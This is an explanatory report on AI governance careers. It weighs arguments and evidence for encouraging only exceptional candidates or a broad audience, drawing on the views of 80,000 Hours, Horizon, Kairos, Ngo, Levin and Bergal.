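# Who should be advised to pursue a career in AI governance, and how to judge one's own talent for it

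## AI governance careers and the people who recommend them

AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that shape how companies build artificial intelligence and how everyone else uses it. People do this work in legislatures, agencies, think tanks, advocacy groups and AI companies, and many of them are staff who support the others. Since the late 2010s, a handful of organisations have urged people to pursue these careers, mainly because they worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Many people listened, and some posts now draw hundreds of applicants, so anyone who gives career advice has to decide whether to encourage everyone who cares about the subject or only those with an unusual talent for it.

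### What the work consists of

In 80,000 Hours' early *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". He preferred "societal" to "governmental" because so many of the decision-makers work outside government, which also makes the jobs varied.

Most newcomers to AI governance picture policy research. A researcher works out which rules would reduce a given risk, whether a legislature could pass them and how an agency would enforce them. In 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, advertised a fellowship of this kind on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*, for a Research Scholar in London or Washington, paying $75,000. Such work can take years to have an effect. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, the Center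 for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and its researchers were ready to testify to Congress once interest grew.

Government jobs put people closer to policy decisions. For example, a staffer on the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation helps write legislation on AI research and industry standards. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, committee staff do more of the drafting than members' personal staff, but their jobs are harder to get, so people often start in a member's office and move to a committee later.

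Nathan Calvin is an example of someone who works in advocacy. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) introduced him as senior policy counsel to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which had worked on SB 1047, a California bill to regulate AI. Part of his job was to argue for the bill in public and answer objections.

Operations and programme management get less attention. In a typical example, the Horizon Institute for Public Service advertised for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Content)* in Washington in 2025, at $85,000 to $110,000 or more. The associate would run a training programme for aspiring policy professionals and help build a careers website.

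80,000 Hours sorted the field slightly differently in 2023, into six categories, adding work inside AI companies, outside auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. Any such list is a bit arbitrary, but the jobs do reward different strengths. 80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) points out that technical expertise counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional offices. Other barriers have nothing to do with ability. Most federal posts require US citizenship, and jobs in Congress nearly always go to members of the right party. So asking whether someone is good enough for "AI governance" only makes sense with a specific job in mind.

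### Who gives the advice, and who pays for it

The best-known adviser is the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Its current strategy focuses on helping people into work that makes advanced AI go well (80,000 Hours, 2026). The organization runs a website, a podcast, a video team and a job board, advises people one-to-one, and searches for candidates on behalf of employers. Its newsletter has over 500,000 subscribers.

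The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs a fellowship that trains experts on AI and biosecurity and places them in the US federal government or in think tanks. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, it also offers workshops, career support and the website Emerging Tech Policy Careers, which has more than a hundred guides. BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety and governance, mostly to people considering a move into the field. BlueDot's team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Students often first hear the advice to enter the field from a university group such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, and Kairos runs a fellowship to train the organisers of such groups.

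Much of the money behind this advice comes from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025. It is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose *Our donors* lists about £45 million in total donations by January 2026 and puts Coefficient in the bracket above £20 million. The grants that Open Philanthropy listed include $6.6 million for general support in October 2024 and a further $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. It also recommended a grant of $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, according to Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main backers, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists Horizon's grants for 2024, including $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from the Vanguard Charitable Endowment Program, two charities that manage giving on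 behalf of other donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $400 million and that of Longview Philanthropy, the next largest funder, at $60 million.

None of this makes the advice wrong, and 80,000 Hours discloses the tie where it lists Coefficient among the organisations it recommends. But 80,000 Hours and BlueDot share a funder, and 80,000 Hours directs its readers to BlueDot's governance course and to Horizon's website. The same encouragement from all three is therefore weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be.

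### Three meanings of "recommend"

Much of the disagreement about who should get this advice comes from running together three different acts.

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of impactful careers, swapping it with technical research on AI safety. A ranking like this is a claim about what the path offers people who suit it, and gives no information about whether a particular reader does.

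An adviser can also urge a particular person to enter the field, either on an advising call or by recommending them to an employer as a headhunter. In both cases the adviser has seen the person's CV and can say no. 80,000 Hours chooses whom to help in this way by how much difference it expects its help to make.

An adviser can instead urge people to try the work and see whether it suits them. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) welcomed applicants "from all backgrounds and experience levels". A few months earlier, the institute's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) had asked for people interested in "exploring their fit for policy or government careers". Exploring in this way takes some time but doesn't commit anyone to a career.

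An adviser could consistently put AI governance first in a public ranking, encourage thousands of people to take a short course in it, and then tell most of those who ask for personal advice to do something else. In practice the public ranking reaches by far the most people, and they have no one on hand to tell them whether it applies to them. 80,000 Hours aims at people "unusually high in ability", but it is relaxed about reaching others because most of its programmes cost almost nothing per extra user, which makes attracting them "not very costly for us". This reasoning does not cover the downsides for those other people.

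### How the advice has changed

The advice has always been aimed at some people more than others. The summary of 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised July 2023) urges "a significant number of people" to build expertise and estimates there is potentially room for hundreds. It singles out Americans who have attended, or could get into, a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning.

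The sharpest statement of a threshold is in a review of AI policy careers that the co-founder of 80,000 Hours posted to a discussion forum on 9 November 2021. Benjamin Todd (2021), in *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, wrote that until recently it had been very hard to enter the path as a researcher without quickly becoming one of roughly the top 30 people in the field. (The text also mentions that GovAI was hiring "as of December 2021", so someone must have touched it up after the posting date, and the sentence about the 30 may itself be older.)

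It is easy to read too much into that sentence. Todd was already using the past tense in 2021, and the sentence applied only to research. Policy positions, Todd went on to say, "could absorb hundreds of people". The sentence was also mainly about how few research positions existed. The review counted only a handful of researchers working on AI strategy or policy with a long-term view, and in a field that small a newcomer has to be near the top to get a position. If funders pay for more positions, the bar drops even though the work is as hard as before. Elsewhere in the review, Todd did set a standard closer to talent, saying that research posts would typically require the ability to get into a top-ten graduate school and a deep interest in the issues.

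80,000 Hours became more enthusiastic about AI governance as the field grew. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it wrote that AI governance "could be many people's highest-impact option". In 2024 it moved AI governance to the top of its ranking, citing, among other reasons, a particularly large increase in the number of roles, governments that seemed readier to act, and industry pushback against regulation. It added that it was excited to encourage "(even) more people" to get involved. In 2025 it narrowed the whole organisation's focus to advanced AI, which it described as "taking a bet" that might fail.

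Advice in 2026 distinguishes more between jobs than earlier advice did. In February, 80,000 Hours told its newsletter readers that some policy roles are much more promising than others and advised them to match their skills to the position. Its current public list, *Top career paths*, has more than twenty entries and labels six of them "key bottleneck". Technical governance, which applies technical expertise to policy, is one of the six. AI policy research and AI policy work in the US government are listed without the label.

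80,000 Hours sets no talent threshold in its 2026 reviews of the research and government paths. For research, it asks for the ability to find questions that matter, write clearly, decide well on limited information and take criticism, and it calls prior research experience the most important qualification. It also suggests when to stop working alone if the feedback is poor. For government, it asks for knowledge of the subject and the institutions, and especially for skill at building relationships. It has dropped the top-ten graduate school criterion, although advanced degrees still help.

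80,000 Hours says of government work, "If you are well suited to this career, it may be the best way" to have a social impact. The same sentence was already in Todd's 2021 review, so it isn't a gentler replacement for the old talk of the top 30. 80,000 Hours also uses this stock sentence word for word in its review of fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for AI safety). The advice depends on whether readers are well suited to the career, which they have to judge for themselves.

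80,000 Hours still believes that ability matters a great deal. In its strategy document, it assumes that career impact in the most important areas is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for much of the total. This belief now shows in the audience it chooses, so a reader of its career reviews is unlikely to come across it.

### The terms of the argument

Settling the "if" takes a few ideas that people tend to blur.

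In this report, talent means how well a person would perform a given kind of work after reasonable training. A person can be talented at one kind of work but not another. For example, someone may write excellent policy memos but be very bad at the informal conversations through which much of Washington's business gets done.

Judging personal fit requires comparing the person with others who would take the path, and the path with the person's alternatives. A machine-learning engineer might make a better policy researcher than most applicants and still fit the path poorly, if they would do far more good in technical safety work.

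An estimate of one's own chances best starts with the base rate, the share of comparable people who succeed. Of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached, nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety jobs, or about one in seven. A new student might start from that figure, though it mixes technical jobs with governance ones and may include people who had such a job before they enrolled. The student can then adjust the estimate using personal evidence. 80,000 Hours made a similar adjustment in its article on US policy. A very simple model implied that a federal employee in Washington could expect to spend 6 per cent of a career in the Senior Executive Service, the government's senior managers, and 80,000 Hours guessed that its average reader would do better. That may be right, but it is always easy to find reasons to raise an estimate of one's own chances.

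Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. If a think tank hires an analyst and the runner-up would have done the job nearly as well, the analyst's counterfactual impact in that post is small, however good the work. The same reasoning applies to advisers. 80,000 Hours credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers rather than 1,000, assuming for illustration that its courses made each of those people around 10 per cent more likely to join the field.

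Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A well-calibrated person who gives each of ten applications a 20 per cent chance should expect about two offers. Someone who makes the same estimates and gets no offers has had some bad luck or was too hopeful, and ten applications are too few to tell which.

Some people think advisers should recommend AI governance careers only to exceptional candidates, because jobs are scarce and the best performers do most of the good. Others think advisers should recommend them widely, because the field needs many kinds of workers and nobody can reliably identify the best ones in advance. A middle position is that advisers should encourage interested people to try the work on a small scale, and that both the adviser and the candidate should see how it goes before deciding about a career.

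## The case for recommending the work only to exceptional candidates

Hardly anyone defends the whole view that advisers should recommend AI governance only to exceptional candidates. Four arguments support it, but they rest on different premises and would exclude different people.

### Scarce posts and outsized performers

The argument from scarcity has two premises: there are few posts, and a few people produce most of the value in them. If so, an average person who wins a post adds little, because the next candidate would have done much the same, while an outstanding person adds a lot. On this argument, advisers should focus on finding outstanding people and encourage everyone else to look elsewhere.

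80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) explores the premise about performance with a spreadsheet model that draws imaginary applicants at random and compares the best with the runner-up. In one version, ability is normally distributed, roughly like height, so most people are near the average and nobody is ten times better than anyone else. In the other, it is log-normally distributed, roughly like income, so a few people are far above the rest.

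If ability is normally distributed, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up shrinks as more people apply, and levels off at around 0.3 standard deviations. With log-normal ability the gap grows, because a bigger pool is more likely to include someone from the far end of the tail. In a pool of 100, the best applicant scores on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the runner-up about 2.15. If those scores measure output directly, losing the best applicant is a modest setback. In the log-normal case, output is the exponential of the score, so the best applicant produces about 12 times as much as a typical one, and the runner-up less than 9 times as much.

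So when an employer hires one person, having many applicants doesn't necessarily make the winner replaceable. But in the log-normal version, 80,000 Hours found that the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. A fellowship that admits ten people would therefore lose very little if the tenth went elsewhere, and fellowships are among the best ways into AI policy.

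80,000 Hours was unsure whether real jobs follow the log-normal version. Some evidence suggested that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine. Applicants may also differ less than the general population, since hopeless candidates don't apply and the most talented look for more senior jobs. Employers misjudge people too, so the candidate they rank first is often not much better than the one they rank second. When 80,000 Hours added random ranking errors to the model, the gaps shrank.

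Even if the long tail is real, it could support almost the opposite conclusion, which is the one 80,000 Hours drew. If a few people are far better than the rest, employers gain by looking at more candidates, and the thousandth applicant can be almost as useful as the hundredth. Telling average people to stay away only helps if they or their advisers know that they are average. The argument needs a third premise, that people can recognize talent before someone has done the work, and the model gives no support for that.

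While recruiting for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, Carrick Flynn wrote in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017) that the field's main questions were too tangled for ordinary policy research. Nobody knew, for instance, whether tighter or looser intellectual property law for machine learning would be better. Until someone untangled these questions, Flynn thought, most people who wanted to help, "even extremely talented people", would struggle to contribute directly. But Flynn also thought that the talent for untangling them had little to do with other talents and was very hard to spot in advance. The only good sign was having done it before, so Flynn suggested that people who were unsure of their ability pick a question, try it and send in the result if it went well. Flynn urged everyone else not to lose heart, but to build skills and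 get into positions of influence.

The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", and the bottleneck may well have eased. In *AGI safety career advice*, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2023) told newcomers to choose one narrow topic, such as the gaps in US export controls on China. He thought it very plausible that someone with no background could advance the frontier of knowledge on such a topic within six months.

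Scarcity is a better reason for applicants to be realistic than for advisers to turn them away. Someone one standard deviation above average has about a one in five chance of being the best of ten applicants, and someone two standard deviations above average has about a one in ten chance of being the best of a hundred. These odds are the same in both versions of the model, since stretching the tail doesn't change anyone's rank. 80,000 Hours still encourages people to apply for jobs they don't expect to get, partly because it thinks a job is usually worth many times the effort of applying.

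### Policy work that does harm

AI policy work can also make the world worse. If less able people make more mistakes, and mistakes in this field are harmful and hard to undo, advisers should discourage them even when there are plenty of jobs.

In its review of US government work, 80,000 Hours lists three ways people can do harm by accident. They can politicise AI safety by tying it to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. They can give the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is, or that the risks are lower than they are. And they can hold back technology that would have been extremely beneficial. Mistakes in government can do more harm because even small policies can have large effects, and reversing a bad policy is much harder than correcting a misguided think tank report. 80,000 Hours also warns that staff in national security jobs may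 lend legitimacy to dangerous uses of AI.

Poor work can also damage policymakers' trust, which everyone else in the field needs. Michael Aird's *Types of downside risks of longtermism-relevant policy, field-building, and comms work* quotes a list of such risks by the grantmaker Asya Bergal. One is that policymakers come to see people who care about the long-term future as incompetent or unpleasant to work with. Another is that a weak project is already in place, so policymakers expect later, better groups to work through it.

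In *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, 80,000 Hours says AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest area it recommends. People still dispute whether the problem is legitimate, success is hard to measure, and much of the work is coordinating groups with conflicting interests. In such a field, even work that is merely mediocre does some damage. Outsiders judge a field by the work they take to be typical, and any paper might be the first a promising student reads. Several forgettable papers could put that student off, even if each adds a little to what the field knows.

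This is a serious argument for high standards, but brilliance does little to prevent most of these harms. Two of 80,000 Hours' examples involve very able people. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he was earning money to give it away. FTX's collapse and the fraud charges that followed badly damaged the reputation of the causes he had associated himself with. In the 1840s, the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis discovered that hand-washing saved patients' lives, but he fell out with his colleagues, and they abandoned the practice. Both men would have passed a test of talent, but Bankman-Fried failed through a lack of integrity and Semmelweis partly through poor communication.

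Even careful, clever people can do harm if they act alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that several people each estimate the value of a risky project, and any one of them can launch it. The decision then rests with whoever is most optimistic. If each person's estimate is right on average, with random errors with a standard deviation of one unit, the most optimistic of ten people will overrate the project by about 1.5 units, and the most optimistic of a hundred by about 2.5. More entrants make the problem worse, which supports restricting entry, but admitting only talented people would not remove it. 80,000 Hours recommends asking other informed people first, and dropping the project if a significant minority expect it to do significant harm.

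Most of its other remedies are about training and oversight. It suggests that newcomers start at an established organisation that can supervise them, and generally spend one to three years in an area before they lead projects or take on higher-stakes work. It also recommends more vetting when the stakes are higher, so a student who organises a few university events needs much less than someone who campaigns for a major change in government policy. The argument from harm therefore supports screening for judgement, especially in jobs that are public or independent, but gives little reason to keep a careful person of ordinary ability out of a well-supervised junior post.

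Two writers who encourage people to enter the field accept this narrower version. Ngo urges newcomers to take the initiative, except in outreach and political advocacy, where people who know little about the technical details may come across as overconfident. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is wary of work with little guidance. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (2023), he thinks government jobs suit generalists but hesitates to recommend devising new policy ideas alone as a main career option.

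Too much caution also has drawbacks. In *Managing risk in the EA policy space*, Hilton (2019) asked campaigners and people with access to power to consider the risks carefully, but encouraged researchers to make policy suggestions even though their ideas "may well be terrible". This seems right, because a junior researcher with no platform can suggest a bad idea without anyone acting on it.

### Advice that suits one person in a hundred

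A third complaint is that advisers mislead most of their audience if they recommend careers that very few people can enter and say little about ability. On this view, they should say plainly whom the advice is for.

Aidan O'Gara made the complaint in November 2019, in a comment on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. *EA Forum Prize* (Gertler, 2020) lists O'Gara's remarks on career planning among that month's prize-winning comments. At the time 80,000 Hours had nine "priority paths", including AI policy. O'Gara guessed that 99 per cent of people had "slim-to-none odds" of succeeding in any of them, and that the other 1 per cent had the talent of a Google programmer, a student in the top half of Oxford or someone who could get into a top-30 PhD programme.

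The figure is a guess about people in general. Readers of 80,000 Hours are more educated and ambitious than average, so the paths must suit more than one in a hundred of them, but we can't tell from the comment how many more.

The argument also fits the most prestigious jobs much better than it fits AI governance as a whole. O'Gara suggested that someone who would never reach the US cabinet might still work on AI policy as a congressional staffer, then added a note acknowledging that 80,000 Hours already recommended this. A staff member there replied that the AI policy path was broader than O'Gara thought and included graduate school and 161 jobs then on the organisation's job board. O'Gara later reposted the comment with "slim-to-none odds" changed to "a very tough time".

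O'Gara thought 80,000 Hours was probably right to concentrate on the most professionally successful, and wasn't asking it to turn people away. The comment advised everyone else to start from the careers they could plausibly enter and ask which of those would do the most good.

Still, the staff member conceded that a concrete list of top options draws people in particularly strongly, and that 80,000 Hours had no great answer to this. Readers can also pick up a false impression that no adviser ever wrote down. In *The career and the community* (2019), Ngo remembers once believing that getting into AI safety would be easy, mostly because of the other students around. Ngo couldn't recall reading any article that said so, and called the channel from careful arguments to community norms "very lossy". A warning about talent would spread the same way, so people might hear "you aren't good enough"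 when the adviser meant "these ten jobs are very hard to get".

The complaint is therefore mainly an argument for candid public advice. An adviser could publish the number of applicants for each post, describe the successful ones, and leave readers to decide. Ngo wanted something like this, so that people would have accurate expectations about getting a full-time job and know the risks they were taking.

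Restricting public advice is much less precise than restricting personal advice. If a notice said that only exceptional people should consider AI governance, each reader would have to guess whether they were exceptional. On a call, an adviser can read the person's work, ask what else they might do and discuss a specific job. The adviser may still misjudge their talent, but can explain the judgement and revise it in light of new evidence.

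### Careers that people give up

People who enter AI governance give up another career, and a few of them would have been very successful in it. Ngo worried about this in a 2019 post on jobs at effective altruist organisations in general, but the reasoning also applies to small AI governance nonprofits.

Ngo claimed that people usually achieve much less in their first few years of work than they can later. A new graduate takes up an employer's money and a supervisor's time, and Ngo guessed that the graduate's work typically takes between six months and two years to outweigh this. People can learn the most important skills, such as leading a team, in many jobs and take those skills with them. Conventional success also brings contacts and credentials, which Ngo thought advisers tended to undervalue. Many graduates would therefore do more good in the long run if they first built a career elsewhere.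 Ngo thought someone who did so might be more than ten times as valuable when they returned.

One of Ngo's examples is a senior executive at the World Bank, who can influence whole governments. It would be strange to tell a student to gamble everything on becoming one. But after a couple of years in that career, the student would know much better whether it was possible, and could still switch if it wasn't.

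Ngo also asked how much worse the sixth-best applicant to Open Philanthropy was than the fifth, and whether that difference was bigger than the good the fifth could do by taking effective altruist ideas to a leading think tank outside the movement. Even in the log-normal version of the spreadsheet model, with 100 applicants, the fifth-best would produce only about a tenth more than the sixth. The good the fifth could do elsewhere could easily exceed that difference.

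Ngo admitted that the post contained many unsubstantiated claims and called the guess about graduates "very uninformed". The claim about transferable skills is also weaker for policy, where knowing which official handles which issue can matter a great deal. Some AI governance jobs are also conventional careers. A few years in a congressional office give someone contacts and a credential that employers outside the field recognise, so that person gives up much less by working in AI governance.

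A more awkward problem with using Ngo's argument to support the restrictive view is that the people with the most to lose by leaving a conventional career are often the most talented. The argument from scarcity implies that advisers should recruit these people, while Ngo would have many of them wait. Someone with modest prospects elsewhere gives up less by trying AI governance, so on Ngo's argument an adviser has less reason to discourage them.

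Ngo also did not think that most people fell below the bar. The post says that most effective altruists could make a significant positive difference to the long-term future. Ngo would encourage most people to move into AI safety only if they were fascinated by AI, AI safety or building things, or thought they could become fascinated. This condition concerns interest more than talent, though Ngo expected people to do much better in a field they loved.

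Karnofsky accepts a similar part of the argument. He thinks it is bad to rush into an AI-related job that is a "mediocre fit" and better, if necessary, to build skills elsewhere while waiting for a great fit. He has also pointed out, on an 80,000 Hours podcast, that someone who excels in an apparently irrelevant career gets to know other people who excel, whom they would never otherwise have met, and can persuade them to do good.

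How long anyone should wait depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. In his 2019 post, Ngo looked ten to twenty years ahead. If the most important decisions come within five years, a graduate who spends ten years becoming influential will miss them, whereas a senior official can act now. Benjamin Todd made a similar point in a May 2026 interview summarised by 80,000 Hours, saying that people have to weigh their career stage against the urgency of the risks. By 2023 Ngo was telling people who wanted government jobs to take the standard career advice and then work out how to go faster, for example through a short master's degree or a policy fellowship.

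## The case for recommending the work widely

People who would recommend AI governance widely think that many more people could contribute than currently try, and that many capable people rule themselves out too early, though they rarely claim that anyone could do it well. In *You’re probably underestimating what you can contribute*, Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute tells readers to "lower your standards", meaning the standard they think they must reach before moving into policy.

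### Putting importance before fit

Trevor Levin (2022) argued in *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* that effective altruists should work on the most important thing unless they have good reason to think that differences in their fit outweigh the differences in importance. At the time, he thought the most important thing was technical research on AI safety. In May 2023 he added a note withdrawing that conclusion, though he stood by much of the reasoning. He now thought that most early-career effective altruists should try to contribute to AI governance, whether through research, policy work, advocacy or something else, except for people with "outlier alignment research talent" and people with a very strong fit for other work. Governance had come to seem more tractable to him, and technical research less so.

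Levin nearly reverses the restrictive view, treating governance as the default career and an exceptional talent for other work as the reason to leave it.

Suppose that a given amount of good work in governance is worth ten times as much as the same amount in another field. Someone should choose governance unless they would get more than ten times as much good work done in the other field, and few people have evidence that they would. Levin applied a similar standard to himself. He had gone into policy because he was very interested in it, wrote and talked well, and was a US citizen. He later judged that these reasons were too weak to justify skipping technical research without trying it. Rapid promotion in a competitive policy job, he thought, would have been a pretty good reason.

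He suspected that most people decide for weaker reasons. He observed that people like to spend their time on whatever they already do better than those around them, partly for status. A student who knows several impressive AI researchers may conclude that policy or philosophy would suit them better. But sometimes the researchers seem cleverer only because they use concepts that the student could learn in a couple of weeks.

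Levin's rule works only if the tenfold figure refers to what a person adds. If the runner-up for a governance job would have done it 90 per cent as well, the person hired adds only a tenth of its value, and the tenfold advantage disappears, at least if nobody else would have done the work that person gave up. The rule is also weaker if ability has a long tail, since a few people will be ten times as productive in the field that suits them and should usually work in it. Levin, who thinks impact is fat-tailed, accepts that being world-class at something less important can do more good.

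The ranking may not last as long as a career. Levin's changed within a year. In 2026 he endorsed a paper by Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) argued that many of the people joining technical and policy organisations would do more good by recruiting and training others. Someone who always followed the top recommendation would have changed direction twice in four years. It seems better to treat the top of the list as the place to start looking, which is roughly what Levin intended. He asked people to try technical research for a few months and told them they could quit if they were bored and miserable.

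Trying things takes time, and following Ngo's advice to build a career elsewhere first takes longer. Levin estimated that each year of delay reduces the lifetime impact of a policy career by 10 to 20 per cent. He assumed that advanced AI was about twenty years away and that a person would get about four promotions in that time, each roughly tripling their impact. Someone who starts a year late loses a year at the end, when they would have had the most influence.

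Benjamin Todd replied under Levin's post that this treats a guess about the date as a certainty. Todd instead assumed that AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and that productivity grows by 30 per cent a year, up to a hundred times its starting level. The loss from a year's delay then fell to 6.6 per cent, so a year of training or exploration would be worthwhile if it made someone about 7 per cent more productive afterwards. Todd thought this might be quite achievable. But in a model like Todd's, the loss from a year's delay is always at least the annual chance that AI arrives, so someone who puts that chance at 20 per cent would need a much larger gain in productivity to justify waiting.

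### Jobs that reward different strengths

80,000 Hours' *Policy and political skills* describes the skill set as fairly broad and potentially a good fit for a wide variety of people. Being sociable and comfortable around politics helps in many of the jobs, but not all. This breadth supports Levin's default, which would be poor advice if AI governance called for one rare kind of ability.

Academic brilliance may matter less than outsiders expect. In an interview for Jordan Schneider's *Doing Big Things in Policy*, Kumar Garg, who worked in a White House science office, recalled "no good correlation" between how good a scientist someone was and how good they were at policymaking. A scientist can run a laboratory by giving orders, but an official has to work out why a colleague is resisting an idea and what would persuade them.

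Garg's own methods relied mostly on curiosity. When a new budget came out, he would ask how an idea had got into it, learn that a budget examiner had written the first draft, and invite the examiner for coffee. The examiner started on the next budget in the spring, months before it reached the president, and offered to put Garg's questions to the agency. Speechwriters didn't want policy staff to edit their words but always welcomed amazing facts, so Garg made lists of them.

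It is hard to draw a general lesson from that office because everyone there had been good enough to be hired, and a skill that helps people get a job can look useless when you compare only those who got it. Patience and a feel for other people's incentives are also talents, and they may be no more common than scientific ability. Still, Garg's experience is a good reason not to use a doctorate or attendance at a top graduate school to decide who should hear about these jobs.

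Garg also thinks that important problems often have hardly anyone working on them, so a person of no special brilliance can achieve a lot just by working on one. His main example is lead poisoning. Campaigners bought paint in a country's shops, let it dry on paper, had it tested for lead and showed the results to the regulators, who were shocked. In several countries, Garg told Schneider, that alone was enough to change the law. AI governance also has neglected problems, but anyone who proposes to regulate AI companies should expect far more organised resistance than the paint campaigners met.

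Zwetsloot's main advice is that people can move into policy before they feel they know enough, as long as they know where their gaps are and are willing to fill them. People from academia often tell him that they need to understand their subject a little better first, as if they had to settle what China policy should be before applying for a job working on it. A colleague who had been a fellow in Congress told him that a staffer's job is to "mobilize expertise" and that the staffer doesn't have to be the expert.

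The people in Zwetsloot's example are not average, however. They already know enough about AI to see quickly what else they need to learn, and they hesitate out of humility. Horizon is also selective about its fellows and looks for ambition combined with humility. Zwetsloot told Schneider that some people expect everyone to agree with their idea as soon as they have explained it, while others wait for someone to hand them a task. The two groups need almost opposite advice, he said, but a public appeal to aim higher reaches both.

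### The shortage of generalists

In April 2026, Kairos, which trains the organisers of university groups, and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, made a more specific case for widening the search. They argued that the field's tightest bottleneck is generalists, meaning people who can run programmes, manage staff, recruit, make grants or start organisations.

AI safety training programmes mostly produce researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, compared with about 300 in fellowships for other work. Even in Kairos's fellowship, most participants so far have gone on to pursue research.

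Kairos's explanation is that generalists lack the career ladder that researchers have. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, do a project with a mentor, win a fellowship and apply for a junior post, with something to show employers at each step. Someone who might be good at running things has few chances to prove it, and employers are reluctant to trust an untested person with an important programme. Ambitious people therefore train as researchers even when research doesn't suit them.

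The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, received thousands of applications for one round of its three-month policy fellowship. According to 80,000 Hours, IAPS was also hiring someone to help run the fellowship at the time, and only a few qualified people applied.

So someone who fails to get into a policy fellowship might still be the right person to run one, but that doesn't mean most unsuccessful applicants could. Kairos says generalist jobs also receive hundreds of applications, and often no more than five applicants meet the core requirements of commitment to the mission, a good grasp of AI safety and general competence. 80,000 Hours doesn't ask fieldbuilders for specific experience or credentials, but it quotes advice from its staff member Jake McKinnon that sets a high bar: "If you think you’d be good at almost anything, do fieldbuilding."

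Advisers who take Kairos's argument seriously should mention these jobs to far more people, including experienced managers who have never thought of themselves as "AI people". They should not offer the jobs as a fallback to anyone who can't get a research post.

### Whether encouragement changes careers

Advice can relieve a shortage only if people act on it, and Bergal thinks they do. Her team at Coefficient Giving, which funds much of this encouragement, gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She argues that someone who persuades an equally talented friend to join the field for life nearly doubles their own impact, and may spend very little time doing it.

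Levin had been sceptical of this reasoning in 2022. Someone who spends 5 per cent of a career on recruiting needs to add only a twentieth of a person as useful as themselves to break even. But Levin pointed out that if a few people produce most of the value, even three recruits might not add up to a twentieth of a very productive person. A recruiter who reaches many people can therefore still miss the few who would contribute most.

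Bergal's main evidence that people can be persuaded is her team's 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed relatively likely to. They included staff at AI companies and at policy and technical organisations, along with some promising people who were just starting out. When asked for the four most important influences on their careers, with no suggested answers, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent and effective altruism conferences with 12 per cent.

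These are high figures for an open-ended question, and it would be odd if so many people were wrong about their own lives. But Bergal warns that the results may be skewed. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, and people answering a funder's survey may have had the funder's grantees in mind. The answers also mostly reflect events from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a subject that people come across on their own. They are only partly about governance, since no training programme specifically for policy appears in Bergal's list of common answers.

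The survey also left out nearly everyone who took the encouragement and didn't succeed, which is a bigger problem for the broad view. University groups influenced 82 of the respondents. Bergal's team would have counted the same 82 whether those groups had also sent a hundred other people into fruitless job searches or several thousand. An adviser therefore can't learn from the survey what happens to a typical person who follows the advice. 80,000 Hours admits that it is hard to survey people who don't get involved, but it still cites the survey as evidence that fieldbuilding works. It leaves out Bergal's caveats, even though 80,000 Hours was itself the second most common answer.

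A fairer test would compare people who went through a programme with similar people who didn't. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) does this for public-sector fellowships in general, comparing fellows with similarly motivated applicants who did not take part. The People Lab notes that there is little rigorous evidence on whether such fellowships change people's careers, so AI governance is not unusual in lacking it.

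An influence can also be important without being decisive. Two people who work on AI governance at Coefficient Giving described their paths for Bergal's post. Julian Hazell credited a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with a much faster start, but would probably have entered the field anyway. Catherine Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford who already thought about AI safety had sped things up by perhaps six months, though this then led to a summer fellowship. Six months can be valuable if time is short, but it is much less than a whole career.

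Several of the people Bergal interviewed remembered someone singling them out. Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, said that student organisers at Harvard had identified him as promising, urged him to apply for things and made sure he didn't get lost along the way. His story is good evidence for active, personal encouragement, but weaker evidence for telling a large audience to consider the field, because the organisers knew Wu and could judge whether the advice suited him.

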